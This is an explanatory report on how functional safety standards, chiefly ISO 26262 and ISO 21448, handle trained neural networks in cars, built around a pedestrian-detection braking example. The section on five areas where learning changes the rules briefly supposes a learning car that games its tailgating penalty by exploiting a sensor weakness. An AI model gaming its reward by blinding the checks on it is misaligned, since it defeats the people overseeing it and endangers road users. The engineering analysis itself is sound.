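# How functional safety standards classify machine learning components

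## What functional safety standards require and where trained models fit badly

Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on its electrical, electronic and programmable systems working correctly. It covers a car's airbag controller, a factory robot's emergency stop and the computers that move an aircraft's control surfaces. A sharp edge on the robot falls outside it, because that danger doesn't depend on any electronics. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard, IEC 61508. Several industries have their own versions based on it, such as the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Civil aviation has separate documents, written by joint committees of RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe.

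The core of all these standards predates the common use of machine learning in vehicles and machines. ISO and the IEC acknowledged the gap in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that is also available, with identical content, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). At the time, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some forbade it. Standards bodies have therefore had to decide how to classify a trained model, because the classification determines the developer's duties.

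### From hazard to tested requirement

Safety work starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a function could cause harm (the brakes fail to act, or they act on an empty motorway) and judge how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under IEC 61508, designers should first remove the danger from the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. Functional safety belongs to the second step and concerns the protective functions that engineers add because the basic design leaves too much risk.

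In the car industry, the team then writes a safety goal for each hazard, for instance that the car must brake for a person in its path. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), the safety goal inherits the hazard's risk grade, and so does every requirement that engineers derive from the goal.

That grade is the integrity level, and each industry has its own scale. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. ISO 26262 has automotive safety integrity levels, ASIL A to ASIL D, which engineers assign from the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. A function below ASIL A needs only ordinary quality management. Aviation has development assurance levels, DAL A to DAL E. *DO254 User group, an industry initiative* (Sénéchal and Crestey, 2010) explains that these match five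 classes of failure, from catastrophic down to no effect. In all three industries, the level sets how rigorously people must work and doesn't measure how often the finished part fails.

The standards spread this work over a safety lifecycle, which runs from the first concept through development and operation to later modifications, with records at each stage for an assessor to examine. Development usually follows the V-model. Engineers work down the left side of the V, refining system requirements into an architecture and the architecture into specifications for small units. They write the code at the bottom, then work up the right side, testing units against their specifications, the assembled parts against the architecture, and the whole system against the safety requirements. An assessor should be able to trace any piece of the implementation back to the hazard that justifies it. Salay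 and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, point out that this process assumes somebody has fully specified what each component does and that each refinement can be checked against the level above.

### Why hardware has a failure rate and software does not

Nobody can predict when a particular memory cell or solder joint will fail. Across a large population of identical parts, though, the average failure rate is fairly stable, so engineers can express it per hour. They accept such a rate because, according to the chip maker Texas Instruments (2020), all electronic systems fail eventually. Designers can therefore detect random hardware faults and perhaps prevent some, but cannot eliminate them.

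ISO 26262 has numerical targets for random hardware failures. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018) describes the quantity as the average probability of failure per hour over the item's operational lifetime. For the strictest level, ASIL D, the chip maker Infineon lists a target below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in a hundred million hours. Although this figure is often repeated, the heading of the table in the standard calls it only a "possible source for derivation" of a target. In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* treats it as a proposed value and notes that the standard allows other methods.

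Software does not wear out. Every copy of a program is identical and produces the same result from the same inputs and state. If the program fails, the cause was already present at release, such as a misread requirement, a wrong sign or a case nobody considered. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure and defines it as one with a deterministic link to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the process or the documentation. Hardware can also fail this way if a chip's designers make a mistake.

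Engineers could in principle assign software an hourly failure rate by counting how often inputs that trigger failures occur, but they could hardly prove by testing that the rate is low. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, a team needs about 300 million hours (3 ÷ 10⁻⁸) of operation without a failure, or some 34,000 years for one car running day and night.

The committees therefore prescribed development methods. ISO 26262 contains tables that rate techniques at each ASIL as highly recommended ("++"), recommended ("+") or having no recommendation for or against ("o"). In the table on error handling that Salay and colleagues reproduce, graceful degradation is the only highly recommended mechanism at ASIL C, while independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended at ASIL D. Developers show that they applied suitable methods rather than calculating a failure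 rate for the code. As a result, the hardware figures exclude systematic failures (Rajaram, 2020).

### Earlier arguments over hardware and software

The division between hardware and software has determined developers' duties before, most contentiously in aviation. Airborne software came under DO-178B, but engineers could put much the same logic into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they configure after manufacture by writing something much like code. Adams, in *DO-254*, reports that this equally complex logic in silicon was unregulated. Plastow's NASA slides, *Assurance of Complex Electronics*, list among the concerns that developers had used such chips to avoid the rigours of software approval.

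RTCA and EUROCAE released DO-254 in April 2000. Its original scope was wider than programmable logic. Adams lists chips, boards and boxes, and Sénéchal and Crestey call it the first standard for hardware development of any kind. The standard was a response to fears of design errors in increasingly complex hardware. Such errors cause systematic failures, and the hardware field had mostly counted random ones. Programmable logic became central in 2005, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised DO-254 in an advisory circular and narrowed its focus to custom devices such as FPGAs. Until then, Adams writes, many companies had thought the standard oppressive and had evaded or ignored it.

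The FAA circular *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) further divides custom devices into simple and complex. A device counts as simple only if deterministic tests and analyses can comprehensively show that it behaves correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions. The developer of a simple device proposes a short process of defining its functions, verifying them completely, controlling the configuration and checking the build. Any other device is complex, and its developer must satisfy both DO-254 and the circular's additional objectives.

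The argument continued. Fischler, Edel and colleagues (2020), in *Tool Qualification Issues for Airborne Electronic Hardware Programmable Logic Devices*, a report for the FAA, recommended that guidelines recognise how closely the development of complex programmable devices resembles software development, and that they apply parts of DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B. In the car industry, by contrast, the hardware part of ISO 26262 covers both programmable and non-programmable elements, according to BSI, the British standards body. Committees chose according to the errors they feared and the checks they thought developers could carry out, since the physics of the chip did not force either answer.

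### What changes when a model is trained

In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules. For a trained model, developers choose a mathematical structure, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers in it, called weights. The structure is often a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with thousands or millions of weights. During training, the algorithm repeatedly runs example inputs through the network, uses a "loss function" to measure how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. For safety-related uses, developers normally freeze the weights after training and install the model in the product. Running the frozen model on new inputs is called inference. An ML component is the trained model together with the code that runs it.

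The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 compares the bare model, without its weights, to a software library or a compiler, which existing safety principles can often handle. The weights contain the knowledge about the task. The existing lifecycle may still work if the weights are few and engineers can analyse them, but it does not work as it stands if they are too complex to understand, as in most neural networks.

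In a hypothetical case, a car's emergency braking function relies on a camera and a neural network trained to detect pedestrians. A person in a wheelchair crosses the road at dusk, the network does not detect them, and the car does not brake. Investigators find that no hardware failed and that the code ran exactly as its programmers wrote it.

If a trained detector misses a wheelchair user at dusk, investigators have no written rule about wheelchairs to inspect, because the training images and loss function served as the specification. If the images included few wheelchair users in poor light, that shortage may be the closest thing to a cause they find, but an assessor cannot trace a requirement to missing images. The fault is also hard to repair in isolation. In conventional safety software, engineers usually keep the measures against different risks separate so that they can test each one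 on its own. Retraining the detector on new pictures of wheelchair users at dusk changes the same weights that detect cyclists and children, so it may improve detection of one group and worsen detection of another.

A fuller specification would help, but it may be impossible to write. Salay and colleagues question how recognising a pedestrian could be specified, citing evidence that rules capture such human categories only partly and that people also need examples. Developers can still use partial rules. For example, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so they can filter out taller detections. They can also specify the data, such as how many wheelchair users and dusk scenes it must include, and check the dataset against those requirements. The difficulty of writing a specification is also a reason to use machine learning. If nobody can state the rules for a function, learning from examples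 may be the only way to build it, and requiring a complete specification would effectively ban the function.

Developers of ordinary safety software aim for correct behaviour and treat each known deviation as something to fix or justify, whereas developers of an ML component expect some wrong outputs from the start. They estimate the error rate from test data, but the estimate carries only a statistical guarantee, and the rate on the road can differ from it. Dangerous situations also tend to be rare, so the data contains few examples of them. A frozen network is usually deterministic, in that the same image gives the same answer, but its mistakes look random because nobody can predict which image will cause the next one. The failure to detect the wheelchair user therefore arises in the same way as a systematic failure but has roughly the statistics of a random one. This is perhaps its most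 awkward feature for functional safety, which treats the two kinds of failure separately.

Inspecting a large network gives engineers little help in finding the cause of a wrong decision, because each weight contributes a little to everything. In conventional code, they can trace the decision back to the line that produced it. Tests that cover a model's structure are also less informative. The structure of ordinary code partly matches the structure of the problem, so a test suite that exercises every branch also tells engineers something about the cases the code handles. Most models learned from data lack this correspondence. Retraining on the same data can also produce quite different weights, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Some types of model are less opaque. Salay and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian network for weather, which a person can read fairly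 easily because its nodes stand for things like the type of precipitation.

### A bug, a fault or normal behaviour?

Suppose the network misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrian encounters and the car has ten encounters an hour. Then:

10 encounters per hour × 1/10,000 = 0.001 misses per hour

0.001 ÷ 10⁻⁸ = 100,000

The network misses pedestrians 100,000 times as often as hardware may fail under the usual ASIL D target. To match that target, it could miss a pedestrian in at most one of every billion encounters.

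The two rates measure different things. The target covers random hardware failures that lead to the violation of a safety goal, and it would apply here only if the hazard analysis had assigned the braking function ASIL D. A miss also does not always lead to a collision, because the driver may brake, a radar may detect the person, or the encounter may not require braking. The calculation therefore does not prove that the car breaches ISO 26262, but it does suggest that developers cannot treat a network's error rate as another hardware failure rate and expect to reach the target through training. Salay and colleagues think better training data alone is unlikely to bring the error rate low enough at a high ASIL, and they would require fault tolerance around the component, such as redundant recognisers.

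In their report, the investigators can rule out a hardware fault. They have a decent case for calling the miss a systematic failure, or bug, because the same image would produce the same miss and only a design change, in this case retraining, would remove it. But they cannot point to a specific mistake, as they could with a wrong sign in a formula, and the retrained network will still miss someone.

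The miss could also count as normal behavior for the network, since the developers had measured a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and released the product with it. ISO 26262 defines functional safety in terms of hazards from "malfunctioning behavior", according to Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, and the scope statement in ISO (2011) excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. On that reading, the miss is outside the standard, although hardly anyone would call the outcome safe. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such functional insufficiencies, which are limits of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing is broken.

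Whether a missed pedestrian counts as a failure depends on how the requirement is written. Every miss is a failure if the system must detect every pedestrian, but a single miss does not violate a requirement to detect 99.99% of them. In that case, the argument is about whether 99.99% was an acceptable requirement.

### Three ways to classify a trained model

Standards bodies classify trained models in three broad ways. The software classification treats a trained model as software and applies the existing software rules. The developer of the braking network follows the V-model and the tables of methods, adapting any method that relies on readable code. Missing the wheelchair user counts as a systematic failure, and the developer looks for its cause in the data and the training process.

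The technology-class classification treats machine learning as a distinct technology that needs its own rules, and sometimes divides it into grades. TR 5469, for example, sorts AI technology into classes by how far existing standards can cover it. The developer must determine what type of model the network is, then meet additional requirements on data, training and verification. Those requirements should cover errors such as a missed detection at dusk.

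Under the system-property classification, safety is a property of the whole system in its setting, and assessors judge the model by its contribution to system risk. The developer presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. That argument includes the car's other sensors and the operational design domain, which is the stated road, weather and speed conditions in which the system is meant to work. Whether the network's missed detections are tolerable depends on what else in the car would catch them.

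A single document can combine these views by treating the code that runs the network as software and the weights as a special technology, while still requiring an argument about the whole vehicle.

### Which documents bind

The force of a classification also depends on the kind of document that contains it. An International Standard sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics. ISO publishes a technical specification when the subject is still developing or members cannot yet agree on a full standard, intending that it may later become one. A technical report, such as TR 5469, can survey the state of the art but sets no requirements, so a developer cannot comply with it in the way one complies with ISO 26262. A publicly available specification, such as ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, meets an urgent market need and lasts six years at most, after which ISO converts it into a standard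 or withdraws it. These documents gain legal force only when a legislator refers to them or a customer writes them into a contract.

In aviation, regulations are binding, and the regulator names a document it will accept as a way of meeting them. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means, "but not the only means", of showing compliance; an applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also issues acceptable means of compliance, which are not binding, unlike Europe's implementing rules, which are binding in their entirety. According to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*, authorities must still recognise a company that follows these means as complying with the law.

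In practice, companies can feel obliged to follow the optional route. Sénéchal and Crestey, who worked for two avionics suppliers, call DO-254 compliance mandatory for aircraft programmes because authorities and customers both required it. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart of the FAA's software circular, lets a company use an alternative to the recognised route for software. The company must show that the alternative ensures an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for the particular product.

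## ISO 26262: the trained model as automotive software

ISO 26262 covers trained models under Part 6, its software part, by default, because they run on the same processors as other car software and no other part of the standard suits them better. The committee wrote Part 6 before carmakers began using neural networks, for code that people write by hand or that tools generate from engineers' diagrams.

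The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2011), applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), replaced it in December 2018. Its foreword lists the main changes, including requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles and guidance for semiconductors. The list does not mention machine learning, and the clauses on software requirements, architecture, unit design and unit verification contain no rule specific to it. These clauses often use the word "model" to mean engineering diagrams such as state charts.

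A company that claims compliance must meet every requirement of Part 6, unless it shows that a requirement does not apply or has an evaluated rationale for departing from it. A team developing a neural network must therefore justify each rule about readable code that it does not follow.

In 2017, Salay and colleagues explicitly treated an ML component as "a specialized type of software component", so by default the standard's existing software rules apply unless something about learning gives a reason to change them. They define an ML component as a trained model, whether it learned from labelled examples, from unlabelled data or by trial and reward. A programmed component is one implemented in a programming language, by hand or with a code generator.

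### Functions that nobody can fully specify

Engineers at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch had seen a deeper difficulty soon after the first edition appeared. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) traced it to the assumptions engineers make when they turn a safety goal into a technical requirement. An airbag must open in an accident, for example, so its designers have to define an accident in terms a sensor can measure, commonly as acceleration above a threshold. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, the software met its specification, but a pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag opened, and an accident followed.

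Airbag designers can study in advance the small range of accelerations at which it is unclear whether the airbag should deploy. For object recognition, the team has only samples. Thousands of hours of labelled driving video cover a tiny part of the possible situations, and nothing specifies the correct answer for the rest. The software requirements therefore describe a general-purpose learner, which becomes a detector of specific objects only after training. This leaves a gap in the V-model between the safety goal and the software requirements.

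Tests lower down the V-model cannot close that gap. Showing that every untrained neuron in a network computes correctly does not show whether the trained network will recognise a car. The gap also makes it unclear what counts as a systematic failure. A software designer would consider a program basically correct if it handles all the sample data correctly, but someone who starts from the safety goal would call the same program systematically wrong if the samples were inadequate.

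Spanfelner and colleagues proposed accepting some residual risk and measuring it. The company would set a tolerable rate of safety-goal violations for the whole system, identify the conditions that disturb its sensors, test combinations of them until the results were statistically significant, and monitor the cars after release. In their example of emergency braking, a drink can or a gully cover may resemble a car on radar. The company could estimate how often a can lies at the critical distance and angle, or run the system on a large amount of recorded driving and count the errors.

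At a target as strict as the one for ASIL D hardware, direct counting would take hundreds of millions of test hours, which also rules it out for ordinary software. The proposal reduces the testing needed somewhat, because many false detections don't meet the further conditions for a dangerous stop, and a team can estimate those conditions separately. The result then depends on how well the team has modelled those conditions.

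The engineers wanted the second edition to cover these insufficiencies. They argued that excluding them consistently would mean excluding the airbag too, which would make the standard "largely useless and inapplicable". ISO kept the exclusion in the 2018 edition and left insufficiencies to ISO 21448.

### Five areas where learning changes the rules

Spanfelner and colleagues wrote about driver assistance in general and treated machine learning as one of several techniques. Salay and colleagues, who focused on machine learning, searched all ten parts of the 2011 edition for rules on software components that should apply differently to trained ones. They found such rules in five areas, across the hazard analysis in Part 3 and the software rules in Part 6.

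ISO 26262 limits its definition of a hazard to harm from malfunctioning behaviour. A driver who overestimates an automated steering function may stop watching the road, and the system can then contribute to a crash without malfunctioning. The standard does cover foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues find its treatment too simple because automation can gradually erode a driver's skill. They recommend a broader definition. The existing definition already covers some more unusual hazards. For example, a car that learns by trial and reward might learn to avoid a penalty for tailgating by exploiting a weakness in its sensors, so that they no longer detect how close it is to the car ahead. This counts as a malfunction because engineers can trace it to a fault in the reward they wrote.

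Machine learning also introduces new kinds of faults, which can occur in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network. A neuron that randomly changes its connections in a running network is not a new kind of fault, because the cause lies in the ordinary software underneath. All of these faults lead to a wrong output for some input, which is also how most conventional software fails, so the researchers conclude that existing failure analysis still works and that developers mainly need new tools for finding faults. This conclusion is correct but incomplete. An analyst who considers what happens when the detector misses a pedestrian gets the same answer for a network as for a conventional program, but the analysis does not show which pedestrians the network will miss.

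Salay and colleagues agree with Spanfelner and colleagues that training sets leave a gap in the specification, but think it is narrower than it looks. A requirement to identify pedestrians is abstract, but a team can state it completely and trace it to a hazard. If the team also specifies the data, only the mapping from images to answers remains unspecified. Salay and colleagues would relax the demand for a complete specification only for functions, such as perception, that cannot have one.

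The other two areas are how much of the system a developer builds with machine learning and the list of software techniques in Part 6.

### Sorting the software techniques

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition of Part 6, of which 34 apply to single units and 41 to the architecture that joins them. They assumed that developers use machine learning only inside units and program the connections between them. They then sorted the 34 unit-level techniques by whether developers could use them unchanged, would have to adapt them, or could not use them at all.

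Boundary value analysis works unchanged for a trained model because the tester doesn't need to look inside the component. The tester picks inputs at the edges of the permitted range, such as a pedestrian at the greatest distance at which the car must react, and checks the outputs.

A walk-through needs adapting for a trained model. Normally, the programmer leads colleagues through the code while they look for mistakes, but people can't find mistakes by reading a list of weights. It might work if another tool first produced an explanation that people could follow, such as a map of the parts of an image that influenced a decision. Reviewers could then spot bad reasoning without a written specification, because everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like.

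The rule against using one variable name for several purposes is meant to prevent confusion when people read source code. It does not apply to a trained model's weights because they have no names.

About 40% of the 34 unit-level techniques (13 or 14) fell into the inapplicable group. Much of Part 6 carried over directly, including many highly recommended techniques, but most of those belonged to the lower ASILs, so Part 6 fits machine learning least well at the highest risk levels.

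The percentage counts techniques and does not measure lost safety. Ignoring a rule about variable names does no harm if there are no variables to name, but losing a meaningful walk-through removes a chance of finding an error. Salay and colleagues suggest that ISO should write such rules in terms of their purpose, for example by requiring accepted techniques that increase clarity. That would also help developers who use less common programming styles, since the present list favours languages like C. However, assessors would have more to judge, because they would have to decide whether an unfamiliar technique serves the purpose.

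The sorting still applies fairly well to the current edition. By the same counting method, ISO (2018) lists 35 unit-level techniques. The main addition is pair programming, in which two people write code together. The edition also lets developers substitute methods not listed in a table if they give a rationale, which is a small step towards judging techniques by their purpose.

### Rewriting Part 6 for learning

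Two of the researchers, Salay and Czarnecki, later drafted the changes themselves in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which works through the 2011 edition of Part 6 requirement by requirement. They counted 83 methods, eight more than the earlier total, which apparently left out the eight topics for coding guidelines.

They blamed most of the trouble on two obstacles, the lack of a specification and the difficulty of interpreting a trained model. To compare them, they calculated a score for each ASIL:

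S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) ÷ Σ R(m, a)

Here *m* is a method and *a* is an ASIL. R is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. C is 1 if a developer can still use the method under the given obstacle and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of methods that remain usable, weighted by R, and the researchers averaged it over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
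|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer apply. If people cannot interpret the component, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but three quarters of the verification methods do not. A pedestrian-detection network has both problems, a combination the researchers did not score. Only methods that work despite both problems would still apply, so the usable share could be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

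Their first new requirement is a decision gate. If a team can acceptably implement a safety requirement by programming, it must do so. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" qualifies for machine learning because nobody can list what makes something a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki think that detecting obstacles within the same distance could be specified precisely and programmed with radar or laser sensors. In many situations the car could avoid every obstacle without knowing which ones are people. The drink can in the radar example suggests that the two kinds of requirement are harder to separate, since a program that brakes for every reflection will brake for rubbish, and deciding which reflections matter raises the same specification problem.

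For a function that does go to machine learning, the team would have to write the strongest partial specification it can. A sufficient condition identifies some inputs that certainly belong to the class:

input satisfies the sufficient condition ⇒ the output is "pedestrian"

A necessary condition excludes inputs that certainly do not belong:

the output is "pedestrian" ⇒ input satisfies the necessary condition

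A standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs meets the sufficient condition for being a person, and being less than eight feet tall is a necessary condition. Someone in a wheelchair is under eight feet tall but is not a standing figure, so neither rule settles the case and the network has to classify it. The rules also have a gap, because a program that applies them must first recognise legs and torsos, and nobody can fully specify those either.

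A partial specification can also state which changes to an image should not affect how the model classifies an object. For example, a pedestrian is still a pedestrian after moving across the image or when snow is falling. Developers can use such facts to generate more training images and to test the finished model.

Other new requirements concern the data and the choice of model. The dataset must cover dangerous situations better than harmless ones, so that the error rate is lower where an error would do more damage. Developers must choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job and justify any less interpretable choice. The features it uses must be causally connected to what it predicts. For example, a pedestrian detector could not use the average brightness of a picture, even if brightness correlated with the presence of pedestrians.

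Where these measures are not enough, the architecture has to compensate. In one design, when the network's confidence is low, the car follows a cautious rule and treats any object under eight feet tall as a pedestrian. This rule does not help when the network's output is wrong but its confidence is high, and Salay and Czarnecki note that one common measure of confidence becomes less reliable for rare inputs.

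### Are the weights code or calibration data?

Part 6 also doesn't specify which of its existing rules apply to the weights. The program that runs a network is clearly code, but the weights are harder to classify.

If the weights count as code, the developer must describe their design in enough detail for somebody to implement it, follow ten design principles for source code, and measure how much of the code the tests run. The coverage measurement gives little information about a network. A typical inference program performs the same arithmetic on every image, so a test with a single photograph of an empty road may run almost every statement.

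The definition of calibration data fits trained weights better. *Calibration data* (2025), a glossary entry from the EU-funded automated driving project FAME, takes the definition from Part 1 of ISO 26262. Calibration data are parameter values, such as an engine's idle speed, that engineers apply after the software build and that contain no executable or interpretable code. Weights that a team loads into a finished program fit this definition, but the same weights compiled into the program do not, because they are applied during the build. This suggests that the definition was not written with neural networks in mind.

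Annex C of the standard sets mandatory requirements for calibration data. The developer must specify the valid values, their purpose and the known dependencies between them. The data take the highest ASIL of any software safety requirement they could violate. The developer must then verify the specification, check the released values against it and show that the calibrated software performs its safety functions. The data must also be protected against accidental changes. The standard highly recommends plausibility checks at every ASIL, but duplicate storage and error-detecting codes only at ASIL D. The developer must also specify the procedures and tools that generate the data.

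Parts of Annex C suit a trained model well. A training pipeline is a tool that generates parameter values, so the annex gives an assessor grounds to examine it, and an error-detecting code can reveal a corrupted weight as easily as a corrupted idle speed. The requirement to specify the values is harder to apply. An engineer can explain why one idle speed is sensible and another would damage the engine, but nobody can explain one weight among millions in this way. A range check would accept the weights of both an excellent detector and a useless one. The developer must also show that the calibrated software performs its specified functions, which is difficult when there is no specification of a pedestrian.

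If the weights are neither code nor calibration data, the developer can fall back on the general provisions for tailoring and rationales. Each company would then devise its own rules and persuade its own assessor. Spanfelner and colleagues warned against individual solutions because they give a company little protection in a liability case and make products hard to compare.

A team at Porsche at first worked around the question by limiting what its model could influence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, by Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, describes the model, a classifier that uses microphones in the wheel housings to judge from tyre noise whether the road is dry. The chassis control adapts to the result. In earlier versions, the control system limited the classifier's influence so tightly that ordinary quality management was enough. The team then wanted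 to relax the limits to gain more benefit, which brought an ASIL B requirement that the classifier must not report a dry road when the road is not dry.

The team applied the ASIL B rules of ISO 26262 to the hardware and software that execute the classifier. It built a separate argument, based on the principles of ISO 21448, for wrong answers from a correctly running classifier. The team listed the properties of tyres, road surfaces and the air that could alter the sound, and found too many combinations to test even for this simple function. It used expert judgement to reduce the number, for instance by testing only the smallest and largest tyres. If predictions conflicted, the system chose "not dry", which reduces performance somewhat but does not affect safety.

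Burton and colleagues consider the resulting case convincing, but they had advantages that the developer of a pedestrian detector lacks. The algorithm had only two possible answers, one of which was always safe, and experts could inspect the typical sound patterns it had learned. A pedestrian detector has no answer that is always safe, because braking for a person who isn't there can cause a rear-end collision.

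### Networks that drive the whole car

All of these approaches assume that the trained model is one part of a larger design. A developer can instead train a network "end to end" to turn sensor readings directly into driving commands. A 2016 network by Bojarski and others, for example, steered a car from raw sensor data without separate components for finding lanes and planning a path. Salay and colleagues discussed this network and advised ISO not to encourage end-to-end training and to allow learning only within single components.

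Carmakers have not followed this advice. Tesla moved its driver-assistance software to an end-to-end network with version 12 in 2024, and by 2025 the British company Wayve was developing one for other manufacturers. There were two main reasons for the advice, and one has held up better than the other.

Salay and colleagues objected to end-to-end training partly because of the data it needs, citing work showing that it in some cases requires exponentially more examples than a system with a programmed structure. Large fleets of customers' cars can now supply far more driving data than research vehicles could, so the need for data is a weaker reason to doubt that such networks will drive competently. However, competent driving in ordinary conditions is still poor evidence of how a network will handle rare dangers.

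The other ground was structural and still holds. Part 6 requires engineers to divide the software into a hierarchy and allocate safety requirements down to its units. At every ASIL, ISO highly recommends an appropriate hierarchy and components of restricted size and complexity. The standard's signs of excessive complexity include difficulty in reaching the required test coverage and a design that only a few experts can understand. An end-to-end network has layers, but they don't correspond to jobs such as finding pedestrians. Researchers may find parts that seem to do such jobs, but further training can rearrange them.

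Each component takes the highest Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) of any requirement allocated to it. In a modular car, a team may be able to apply strict requirements to the braking function and lighter ones to a convenience feature. If one network performs both functions, the stricter requirements apply to the whole network.

The standard does not forbid such a design. Its size limits are to be balanced against other considerations, and a company can justify departing from them. A supervised system may also receive a lower ASIL from the start, because the rating takes account of how well the driver could control a failure. The lower rating is doubtful if good automation makes drivers less attentive, which is the hazard that Salay and colleagues thought the definition missed.

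A company could try to follow the spirit of the advice by treating the whole network as one component and surrounding it with a programmed safety envelope, which limits it to actions known to be safe. Engineers would then concentrate their rigorous work on the envelope. This works only if they can state what is safe without relying on the network's own recognition of people and vehicles, so they would still have to specify what an obstacle is. Salay and Czarnecki's adapted version of Part 6 does not address this approach because it excludes end-to-end systems.

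### The third edition

ISO is revising the standard, but it confirmed the 2018 edition in 2024, so that edition remains current for now. *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, gives 21 October 2024 as the start of work on the new Part 6 and lists it as a working draft, an early stage at which the working group is still writing the text.

The best recent timetable comes from Omnex, a training company, rather than from the committee. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) lists mid-2026 as the deadline for comments on the first draft, the last quarter of that year for a second draft, the end of 2027 for the draft for a wider vote, and the second quarter of 2028 for publication. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024) gave late 2027 as the expected publication date, so the schedule seems to have slipped by about half a year. Part 6 received around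 300 comments, the most of any part.

There are only early plans for the contents of the third edition of ISO 26262. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL expected the new edition to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and extend Annex C to cover its configuration. The Chinese version of the post, *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), also lists guidance on handling training data and alignment with ISO/PAS 8800, which contains a later official analysis of the gaps. UL wrote this before the formal project began, and the committee may have changed its plans. In 2026 Omnex still listed training data and the drift of neural networks among the gaps that the committees needed to address.

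Extending Annex C would bring the treatment of weights closer to that of calibration data. Whether this worked would depend on what replaced the requirement to specify valid values. Rules about the training data and the measured performance of the whole model would be more useful than a permitted range for each weight.

### What Part 6 demands of the pedestrian detector

Until then, the team that builds the braking network works under the 2018 text. Suppose the hazard analysis has assigned ASIL D. The team must write software safety requirements for the detector and trace them to the goal of braking for people. It must also analyse how the detector could fail and add mechanisms to catch errors, such as a comparison with the radar. The standard highly recommends inspection and static analysis of the program that runs the network. It also highly recommends fault injection, in which testers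 corrupt values, for example by altering weights at random, to see how the component reacts.

At ASIL D, the standard also highly recommends a demanding measure of test coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The code around a network may contain few such decisions, so a small set of test images could achieve full coverage without including any wheelchair users.

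Unit testing under the 2011 edition had to demonstrate the specified functionality, and Salay and Czarnecki read this to mean that every failure on the test set is serious, whatever the ASIL. A network that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 will fail some tests. If the team keeps retraining until those failures disappear, it has in effect trained on the test set and can no longer use it to estimate performance on the road. The 2018 edition calls for evidence that the unit fulfils its requirements, so the same problem arises unless the team writes an error rate into the requirement. Part 6 gives no guidance on what rate would be acceptable.

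ISO 26262 has no rule on how many wheelchair users the training images should include, how many of those images should show dusk, or who should check the labels. The mechanisms in Annex C should detect a change to the weights caused by a memory fault after release, but they would not reveal that the network had never learned to recognise a wheelchair user, because they only check that the weights are intact.

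## ISO 21448: errors that occur without a fault

ISO deals with misses of this kind in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

### Why SOTIF left ISO 26262

The need for such rules emerged while ISO was revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, according to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). The committee first intended them as Part 14 of ISO 26262. Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards* reports that the subject was so broad and complex that it delayed the whole revision, and that the committee moved it into a separate document.

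*AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262* (Yoshida, 2019) reports that Kurt Shuler of the chip-technology company Arteris recalled a "close vote", with sceptics questioning the need for another standard. Shuler thought SOTIF was useful and necessary but not sufficient. Riccardo Mariani, Intel's chief functional safety technologist, told Yoshida that ISO 26262 was not enough and mentioned the "Uber accident", in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

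ISO 26262, the older standard, assumes that the intended function is safe and covers faults that make the system deviate from it, as ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to ISO 21448. The committee therefore used malfunction as the boundary between the two standards. An analysis of those faults does not reveal the problem when the car does what its designers intended but the design itself is inadequate.

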